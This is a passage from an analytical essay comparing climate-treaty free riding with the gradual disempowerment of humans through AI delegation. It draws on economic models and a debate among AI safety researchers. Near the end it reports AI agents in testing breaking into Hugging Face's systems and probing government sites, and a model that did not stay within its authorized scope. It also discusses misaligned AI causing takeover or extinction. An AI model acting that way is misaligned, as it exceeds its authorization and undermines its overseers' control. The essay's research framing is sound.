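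Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, ran survey experiments in which people were less willing to support policies with distant benefits, largely because they doubted that the benefits would arrive. Impatience may therefore not be the main reason voters resist such policies.

The physical delay between emissions and damage would exist even if everyone weighed the future perfectly. In *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, Ricke and Caldeira (2014) calculated that a tonne of carbon dioxide has most of its effect on temperature within about ten years. The effect then lasts for more than a century, while the damage grows as warming accumulates. Nordhaus notes that in one of the Stern Review's more severe scenarios, the average loss is less than 1 per cent of world output in 2050, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200.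 This delay gave governments in 1990 a reason to wait for proof. It is hard to say how much the delay slowed them, since many kept putting off action after the proof arrived.

Recent American decisions are even harder to explain as discounting of the distant future. EPA expects its repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles to save Americans money. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the repeal will instead cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years, and most of the people who would pay are alive now.

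### Ten years instead of a hundred

If the harm from AI delegation arrives within a decade or so, the choice between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's matters much less than it does for climate change. A loss of $1 trillion in 10 years is equivalent to a loss today of $870 billion at Stern's 1.4 per cent, or $585 billion at Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent. Either figure would justify a large effort to prevent it.

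Discounting could still matter if the loss were permanent. A loss of $1 trillion every year, starting in ten years and never ending, has a present value of about $63 trillion at Stern's rate and $11 trillion at Nordhaus's. Discounting could also matter if AI made economies grow much faster. With growth of 10 per cent a year and Nordhaus's other values, the formula gives a discount rate of 21.5 per cent, so the present value of a loss ten years away is 14 per cent of its full amount.

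That last result makes sense for lost money, since people would be much richer, but it makes less sense for lost influence. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, point out that growth makes manufactured goods plentiful but not natural ones such as wild places. Natural goods therefore become relatively more valuable, which partly cancels the discounting. A say in how society is run might likewise become more valuable to people who have plenty of everything else.

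### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones models a more direct trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained, and Jones asks how long they should continue.

Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds 0.1 of a year's consumption and carries an expected loss of life worth 0.01*v*, so continuing is worthwhile as long as *v* is below 10. Jones starts *v* at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra money becomes less valuable to them while life keeps its value. How fast it rises depends on *η* from the Ramsey formula.

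| | *η* = 1 | *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until people should stop | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Consumption by then | 55 times as high | 1.57 times as high |
| Chance of extinction by then | 33% | 4% |

In the climate dispute, raising *η* from 1 to 2 weakened the case for precaution, because it made the losses of rich descendants count for less. In Jones's model of AI, it strengthens the case, because extra wealth then does less to compensate for the risk of death. Someone who shares Nordhaus's view of *η* should therefore be much more cautious about AI in this model than someone who shares Stern's. Jones accepts more risk in a version where AI also lengthens lives, since people then trade one risk of death for another. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of the model, allows the economy to grow without AI, which weakens the case for taking high risks.

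Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum could justify spending 5 per cent of national income annually, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even when he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its income to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent from Covid-19.

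*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023) praises the simplicity of Jones's model but stresses the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The general conclusion depends less on Jones's numbers, though. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

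All of this is about extinction. Jones's two worst cases, as Gilson (2026) reports them, are someone using AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, and an AI wiping people out itself. Gradual disempowerment might leave everyone alive, and regulators have no figure like the $10 million for the loss of a say in government. Still, whether the result is extinction or disempowerment, many of the people who gain from AI now would also bear the loss. A driver in 1965 could expect to die before the worst of the warming, but a manager who replaces a department with AI this year may well be alive when the consequences arrive. People's concern for their own future could therefore motivate some of the restraint that climate policy needs concern for strangers to motivate, though it would not stop free riding.

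### What could still cause delay

The benefits of delegation usually come first. A firm sees the savings this quarter, and users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave more approval than usual to the conversations that risked disempowering them. Harm that arrives in ten years would affect most of today's voters, but most of today's leaders would have left their jobs by then. A US president can win at most two four-year terms, and a chief executive may leave sooner. Former leaders will live with the consequences too, but their successors will probably get the blame.

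Doubt could have a larger effect than either. At Stern's rate, a harm of $1 trillion in ten years is worth $870 billion today if it is certain. To someone who gives it a chance of about 1 in 185, it is worth $4.7 billion, the same as if it were certain but a century away and discounted at Nordhaus's rate. Many people sincerely give gradual disempowerment a chance that low, and if they are right, spending little on it is sensible. Unlike a discount rate, doubt can shrink as evidence comes in. Measured temperatures eventually matched what climate models had predicted, but we have no agreed measure of human influence yet, so doubt about disempowerment could persist even while it was happening.

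## States that refuse or leave

The ten countries in the earlier model would all vote for cuts ten times as deep if the vote bound everyone. But no authority stands above states to bind them, so a climate treaty lasts only as long as its members prefer to stay in it. A treaty is a *self-enforcing agreement* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that few countries stay in such a treaty when cooperation would bring large gains, and that a treaty most countries stay in changes little.

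### Why the coalition stops at three

Suppose *k* of the ten countries sign a treaty and choose their cuts to maximize their combined payoff, with *b* and *c* still equal to 1. Each member counts the benefit to all *k* members, so it cuts *k* units. Outsiders still cut 1 unit each. Total abatement is therefore *k*² + (10 − *k*). A member's payoff is that total minus *k*²/2, and an outsider's is the total minus 1/2.

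| Members | Total abatement | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | What a member gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | none left | 31.5 |

A country that leaves a treaty of four cuts 1 unit instead of 4, which saves it 7.5. The three remaining members then consider the benefits to three countries instead of four, so they cut 3 units each instead of 4, and total abatement falls from 22 to 16. The country that left loses 6 from this drop, for a net gain of 1.5. In a treaty of three, a member that left would save 4 and lose 4, so it has no reason to leave. Other countries have no reason to join, since a fourth member would get 14 instead of the 15.5 it gets outside. Larger treaties therefore lose members one at a time until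 three are left. Total abatement is then 16 out of a possible 100, and the seven countries outside the treaty do better than the three in it.

In a treaty with *k* members, a member gains (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2 by leaving, however many countries there are. With 190 identical countries, the treaty would still have three members, and all 190 together would make about half of 1 per cent of the emissions cuts that would be best for them collectively.

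A treaty that lapses unless all ten countries join doesn't fix this, because a holdout has no reason to believe the others would let it lapse. If they did, every country would go back to 9.5 instead of getting the 50 it would receive if all ten signed. But the other nine could get 41.5 each by carrying on without the holdout. Barrett also models countries that meet repeatedly and can punish a defector later. Punishing a defector also hurts the punishers, so they may prefer to forgive. The result is much the same when the model includes only punishments that countries would actually carry out.

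A stable agreement among only three states could achieve far more than 16 per cent of the ideal if those states were among the largest emitters. It would also be the kind of agreement that one state could most easily wreck by leaving.

### The exits

In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that would limit industrialized countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration later signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

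The resolution is weak evidence that American politicians would have accepted limits if other countries had accepted them too. Its clause about economic harm would have let the same senators refuse a treaty that covered every country.

Canada did join the Kyoto Protocol and promised to bring its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent. Canada avoided this by withdrawing. It gave notice in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Barrett (2008) had argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance,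 and Canada's exit illustrates why.

| State and treaty | Decision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Kyoto | Signed 1998, rejected 2001 | Never a member |
| Canada, Kyoto | Notice given December 2011 | Left December 2012 |
| United States, Paris | Exit announced June 2017 | Left 4 November 2020, rejoined February 2021 |
| United States, Paris | Notice given 27 January 2025 | Left 27 January 2026 |
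| United States, Framework Convention | Notice given 27 February 2026 | Leaves 27 February 2027 |

The last row shows the largest step. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 international organizations and treaties, including the Convention and the IPCC, as WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) reports that the formal notice came seven weeks later and takes effect after a year. The United States is therefore still legally a member of the Convention, though it no longer attends the talks.

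This exit may also be harder to undo. Presidents Obama and Biden both joined Paris without a new vote by relying on the Senate's unanimous ratification of the Convention in 1992, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). A future president may not have that option. Other governments have less reason to trust a return. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, recalling that her party had told foreign partners that Trump's first term was an aberration that would not happen again.

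### How other states responded

No other country has left the Paris Agreement since the American exit, and none has asked to leave the Convention, according to the Brazilian president of the 2025 climate conference, quoted in Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina has stayed, although its president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump in outlook.

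Paris has no penalties, so staying in requires very little of its members. That can explain why it has kept so many of them, even though Barrett's theory implies that large treaties collapse. In the ten-country model, a treaty in which each country promises to cut 1 unit would keep all ten members forever and change nothing. Paris probably does more than that, because countries that publish and compare their plans may feel some pressure to improve them. Still, what governments do about emissions is a better test than whether they remain members.

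On that test the response was mixed. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that Britain and Japan continued with their plans. The European Union softened its targets for phasing out petrol cars and weakened some methane rules. New Zealand lowered its methane target, Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers, and Brazil moved to expand offshore drilling. China leads the world in making clean energy equipment but has not taken over the diplomatic role the United States gave up. Nepal's finance minister told them that when America withdraws, "other countries also retreat". But some of these governments also had domestic reasons to retreat, and the war in Iran and rising oil prices had led many of them to focus on energy security. Nobody can say how much of the backtracking the American exit caused.

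Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies, estimates that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will add 0.1 °C to global warming, according to The Brussels Times. That warming would come from American emissions, which a government could have let rise while staying in the agreement. Leaving has more effect on funding and information. *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (News, 2026) reports that the withdrawal opens a large gap in climate funding for poorer countries, and *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the United States withheld its emissions data from the UN for the first time.

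The United States has also gone further than the outsiders in the model, who leave the members alone. According to Newsmax, the Trump administration warned of tariffs on countries that support a carbon tax on shipping. In October 2025, governments at the UN's shipping agency postponed their vote on that tax by a year.

### The conference in Antalya

The 2026 climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November and was the second in a row without an American delegation. It ended on 22 November, two days late, after at least 32 countries, including EU members and Britain, rejected the main political text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). No climate conference had failed this way since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The rejected text acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C within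 a few years and would still reach about 2.6 °C if countries fully carried out their current national plans.

The main dispute at COP31 was over whether to repeat a 2023 promise to move away from fossil fuels. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the final draft left the phrase out but kept references to carbon capture, which opponents feared could justify further fossil fuel production. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a different account to Hürriyet Daily News, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier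 decisions and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

The American absence was not the direct cause of the collapse on any of these accounts. The states that attended could not agree, and because the talks work by near-consensus, a state can block a text without leaving. The conference did settle 36 narrower items, including rules for a work programme on finance. A year earlier, more than 80 countries had backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the largest producers had not. The backers accounted for only 7 per cent of world fossil fuel production, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 Ends With Plans to Make More Plans*.

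### Leakage, clubs and border charges

Outsiders in the ten-country model keep cutting 1 unit whatever the members do. In reality, they may emit more when members cut. If European steelmakers pay for their emissions and others do not, some production may move abroad. If Europe burns less oil, oil gets cheaper and other countries buy more of it. Economists call this *carbon leakage* and express it as the percentage of a group's cuts cancelled out by extra emissions elsewhere.

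*The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared a dozen economic models and found leakage of 5 to 19 per cent, with an average of 12. These figures come from simulations, and measured results are mixed. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that Kyoto raised the carbon content of its members' imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent, but China joined the World Trade Organization at almost the same time, which makes Kyoto's effect hard to isolate. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no sign of leakage from Europe's carbon market. Permits were cheap then and heavy industry got most of them free, so the result may not hold at today's prices. Leakage seems to weaken the case for cutting emissions before other states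 do, but not to eliminate it.

Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* proposes a remedy for both leakage and free riding. Members agree on a carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country model, if every member imposes a trade loss of *t* on each outsider, a country that leaves a treaty of *k* members loses (*k* − 1)*t*, so it stays if *t* is at least (*k* − 3)/2. A loss of 3.5 per member is enough to keep all ten countries in the treaty. In Nordhaus's more realistic simulations, a tariff of a few per cent sustained a large club at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff could not.

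Barrett is more doubtful, warning that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A tariff also hurts consumers in the country that imposes it, and the targeted country can retaliate. Barrett would rather split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors, so that a refusal in one does not cause the others to fail.

The European Union's border carbon charge is narrower than a club. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This discourages leakage and gives exporting countries a reason to set their own carbon price, since they then keep the revenue. It gives them little reason to join a wider agreement, because most of their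 exports are exempt whether or not they join. Even so, Chatterjee and Kung list it among the "unilateral trade measures" that developing countries complained about in Antalya.

Governments that might regulate AI already worry about something like leakage. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says that most states are more wary of regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. A border charge would be hard to copy for AI. Customs officers can estimate the carbon released in making a tonne of steel, but they could not tell how many of the decisions behind an imported insurance policy were made by a person.

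### When one refusal is enough

Climate change is an *aggregate-effort problem*, meaning that the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. If nine of the ten countries cooperate and one refuses, they still achieve 82 out of 100 units of abatement. The nine therefore have good reason to keep cooperating, even though they also have reason to resent the tenth.

Eradicating smallpox was a *weakest-link problem*, in which the outcome depends on whoever does least. As long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Weakest-link problems are harder because a single failure ruins the result, but they can also be easier because no state gets the benefit while leaving the work to others. A government that wants the disease gone has a reason to do its part once everyone else has, and rich states have a reason to pay for poor ones.

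AI delegation has features of both aggregate-effort and weakest-link problems. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model describes an aggregate-effort problem, because each automated task slightly reduces the sector's sales. In that model, a rule that covered nine in ten firms would prevent most of the damage. Critch and Russell's production web is closer to a weakest-link problem, because automated companies can undercut those that keep human workers. If one large country let its firms delegate everything to AI, companies elsewhere might have to do the same or close, however many governments had agreed to limit delegation.

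Countries can limit some kinds of delegation without a treaty. Whether Danes can appeal to a human judge depends on Danish law, and Denmark loses little if Brazil automates its courts. The voters who would lose influence can also forbid the delegation, so a country has its own reason to act. The same is mostly true of schools, welfare offices and elections. The holdout problem is therefore worst where delegation affects competition across borders, as in traded industries and armed forces. In frontier AI development, a single careless developer could be enough to defeat a treaty's purpose if its system could do damage everywhere.

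*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, reports that researchers prefer international agreements to national rules because the harm crosses borders and because the global supply chain for AI hardware makes cooperation necessary for checking compliance. Rivals could start with work that threatens nobody's lead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares shared research on risk evaluation and verification to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. This kind of cooperation should be stable even in Barrett's model, because nobody gains much by leaving it, but it would not limit how fast anyone builds AI or delegates to it.

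### What a holdout gains

A country that refuses to cut emissions is free riding. In the delegation model, a firm that refuses to hold back also takes some of the payoff of the firms that do. Suppose nine of the ten firms keep to the joint optimum of 5 units and the tenth delegates 12.5. The tenth firm's payoff rises from 12.5 to about 40.6, and the payoff of each of the others falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Of the tenth firm's payoff, 22.5 is its reward for being 7.5 units ahead of its rivals, and the other nine lose the same amount between them for being behind. Without rivalry (*r* = 0), the tenth firm would delegate 9.5 units and get only 22.6, and the others would get 10.25 each.

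That transfer could grow over time. A company that takes its rivals' customers can spend the money on better AI, and a state can spend its gains on weapons or influence abroad. If a lead one year makes it easier to extend that lead the next, those that show restraint may be unable to punish the holdout later. Burning more coal gives a state no comparable advantage, because it does not make next year's coal much more productive.

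The contrast is easy to overstate. Countries that export oil and gas have gained a great deal of power from other people's emissions, and the United States, a climate holdout, had enough economic weight to threaten tariffs against states that wanted a shipping tax. An AI holdout may also gain less than it hoped, because it could delegate to systems that make costly errors, as Klarna did, or come to depend on systems its own leaders no longer understand. The model's assumption that all the AI does what its owner intends favours the holdout.

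### Whether incentives improve as damage mounts

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) uses two standard games to compare climate change with AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI able to do most of what people can). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, so the players need only trust each other. The essay argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas and become stag hunts once the damage is bad enough, because there is less to gain from defecting. It argues that this gain does not shrink with AGI. Using a capability does not deplete it, the race may have only one round, and neither side can see how far ahead or how careless the other is.

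Mounting damage alone does not turn the climate game into a stag hunt. The essay's long-run climate game is a stag hunt because it ranks mutual cooperation as every country's best outcome, without deriving that ranking from costs and benefits. In the ten-country model, mounting damage means a larger *b*. If *b* doubles, each country acting alone cuts 2 units instead of 1, but all the payoffs quadruple, including the gain from leaving a treaty of ten, which rises from 31.5 to 126. The stable coalition still has three members. The model would become a stag hunt only if a country lost more by leaving than it saved, for example because its exit tipped the climate over a known threshold.

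The historical evidence for the claim is not much stronger. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, the second time with warming close to 1.5 °C. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. Cheaper clean technology did improve countries' incentives. According to the same essay, China resisted binding targets for years and now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Its reasons for making them don't depend on other countries' emissions. In the model, cheaper technology lowers *c*, the cost of cutting emissions, so each country acting alone cuts more, even without a treaty.

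The AI half of the claim fits a race to build AGI better than it fits delegation. A firm that delegates decides repeatedly what to hand over, and it can reverse an early mistake. Damage can also be visible, at least when customers complain. Even in a race, according to the essay, the winner benefits only if it can control what it has built. If racing makes losing control likely, then defecting is a bad choice for the racer too, and the game starts to look like a stag hunt. This happens only if evidence persuades the racers that the risk is real, and some of that evidence arrived in 2026.

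### Restraint in AI since 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Because the statement was not binding and required almost nothing of its signatories, these refusals look more like disagreement about the goal than free riding.

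Companies have since held back some of their own work, mostly after accidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September, after further incidents, it stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (AP, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

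These pauses cost money, and they show that a developer can stop when it wants to. But each company was reacting to failures of its own systems, for which it faced embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble. The pauses are examples of individual control working as it should, and they do not show that a company would hold back to prevent harm that fell mostly on others.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The underlying problem, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it, is that a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards unless an outsider enforces them.

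In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for joint restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate pace across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), and Musk said Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. So the companies matched each other on outside evaluation, which hardly affects who is ahead, but made no comparable commitment on pace, which does affect it.

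On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No Chinese company signed. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their next exchange was due by November, but neither government had agreed to build less AI. In October Trump, who had promised never to "stifle" AI, named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

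Apart from the Paris statement, which mentioned the future of work in general terms, all of these measures concern how a few companies build and test their most powerful systems. They could slow delegation indirectly, by delaying AI that is good enough to replace people. None of them limits what a bank, a ministry or an army hands over to models already on sale. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI might be more tractable than climate change because only a handful of frontier companies and a dozen or two states matter. That is true of developing AI, but millions of organizations might delegate to it.

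The clearest binding limit on delegation is in the European Union's AI Act. It requires that a person be able to oversee and override AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of the justice system. The EU can enforce the rules within its own market, because it can fine firms that break them and foreign firms must comply to sell there. Climate treaties lack such an enforcer. But the high-risk duties are not yet in force, because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready and that European firms needed simpler rules to compete.

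## Whether knowing the danger is enough

A government can believe every warning about climate change and still have a reason to free ride. But climate negotiators had only human experts to advise them, while people deciding how much to delegate to AI could ask systems that know more than any expert and can answer questions about their own situation. Several AI safety researchers think this makes gradual disempowerment unlikely if the systems are intent-aligned, because such systems would warn people that they were losing influence and help them keep it.

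Kulveit and colleagues agree with part of this idea. One of their proposals is to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests and can compete with other AI systems. The dispute is over whether such delegates would be enough.

### The case for AI advisers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the objection soon after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. He expects people to ask AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead, and to choose something else if the answer is that everyone will end up powerless. Shareholders, board members and officials have the most to lose, so they have the strongest reason to ask. Greenblatt doubts that an organisation could delude the powerful people who run it before they had asked for any advice.

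Greenblatt's argument does not depend on cooperation. A country that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's, but a shareholder who refuses to give up voting rights keeps them whatever other shareholders do. He therefore expects ordinary selfishness to leave at least some people in power. He accepts that there might be very few of them, and that poor coordination could lead to wars or severe environmental damage. But he doubts that all humans would lose power to something that isn't human, unless the AI systems were misaligned.

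Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, bases his doubts on three conditions he expects to last: AI systems will mostly not deceive their users in serious ways, they will not get strong property rights before people have good evidence that they are aligned, and there will be no global war. While these conditions hold, owners and politicians would notice bad results and could change course. Roger asks for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than shareholders or dictators. He also asks what would stop a politician from winning votes by objecting if a government let people starve while it built gold statues of AI gods.

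Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that few people would have to cooperate, perhaps dozens in charge of the leading AI companies and the dominant states. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so they could later punish anyone who cheated, and truthful AI systems would warn them if they were heading for disaster. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

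These objections are less reassuring than they may seem. If a few dozen people keep control and everyone else loses it, humanity no longer has collective control in any ordinary sense. Greenblatt and Davidson would call that a different danger from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they may be right, but the distinction would not help the people who had lost their say.

### The IPCC as a trusted adviser

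Another participant answered Roger by pointing to climate change. Governments already had "an 'oracle IPCC report'" that set out the consequences in detail, and their joint response still fell short. Advice to stop also only works if the company or government receiving it is willing to listen. The commenter also pointed out that AI companies keep building more powerful systems, even as their leaders openly discuss the risks, because they expect a competitor to go ahead anyway.

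The IPCC is an imperfect stand-in for an AI adviser. Its reports describe what different emissions paths would do, but its mandate keeps it from telling any government which path to take. It publishes a large assessment every few years and cannot help a minister win over a hostile parliament next week. Many citizens also distrusted it, some because fossil fuel companies encouraged them to. Better advice might have changed some of this.

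But in the ten-country model, better advice would change nothing, because every government already knows all the payoffs. If a government cares only about its own country, an honest adviser would tell it to cut 1 unit and free ride on the other countries' cuts. The adviser could also recommend a treaty, but Barrett's treaty would still have only three members. So an adviser can be intent-aligned and still leave the problem as hard as it was.

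Duvenaud makes the same point with more doubt. He accepts that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions might be enough, but thinks this depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is hard, people may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He considers it an open question whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

Duvenaud imagines local governments in an arms race, each represented by a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed. They might also race to make threats they could not take back, and governments with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated deal for fear of losing out later. Greater bargaining skill makes it easier both to design a good agreement and to hide a trap in one.

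He also uses history to dispute Greenblatt's claim that owners can protect themselves. He told Wilbin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. The parallel supports him only partly, because the aristocrats kept much of their land and influence for generations, and the people who overtook them were human. But it does suggest that knowledge and property don't guarantee a share of new wealth.

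In the same interview, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. Voters would know what they wanted but be unable to vote for it. Wiblin presses him on whether people with more free time and AI help would be more effective activists than ever. Duvenaud agrees that they might, and expects governments to restrict protest for that reason.

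### Advice that people cannot or will not use

An adviser also needs something to bargain with. In a discussion of the essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud compares future humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. The representatives can see companies and the government competing for the land, but they can't create wealth as fast as humans who work for themselves, and they gradually lose influence. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and rent then bankrupts them. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. It assumes, for example, that nobody gives the monkeys secure rights to the forest while they still have influence.

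Critics of Greenblatt's proposal raised the same problem for people who own little. A worker who is worse than robots at every task has almost nothing to bargain with, however good the adviser. The adviser may also face thousands of stronger systems working for a government or a large company. If the state pays for everyone's adviser, it could require advisers to put obeying the law first, and the state could then change the law.

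Some people may not want the advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that only satisfies its users' preferences won't create wisdom the users lack. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief can choose an adviser that won't challenge it. Developers could build advisers that push people towards wiser choices, but then the developers' judgement would replace the users' own. Davidson also imagined most people choosing AI systems that play down long-term risks, though he was building the best case he could for a thesis he doubts. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to conversations that could disempower them, which makes Davidson's scenario at least plausible.

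The adviser objection is strongest where each person can protect themselves and weakest where one holdout can undo the others' work. If only 1 person in 100 follows good advice about keeping their property, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing, and those who listened could help the rest. But if half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to preserve human oversight and the other half refuse to take part, the race to reduce oversight continues.

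### Groups that know the odds

Laboratory games can remove doubt about whether people understood the danger. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, the members of a group must together pay enough to avoid a probable loss for them all. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

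A fair share was €20, half of each student's money. The table's middle columns show what a student could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of loss | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the students could expect to keep more money by paying nothing, so failing was the sensible choice. At 50 per cent, the expected amounts were equal. At 90 per cent, reaching the target was worth five times as much as paying nothing, and every student knew it, but half the groups still failed. Those groups came close to the target. Their members were prepared to pay, but some held back in the hope that others would pay more.

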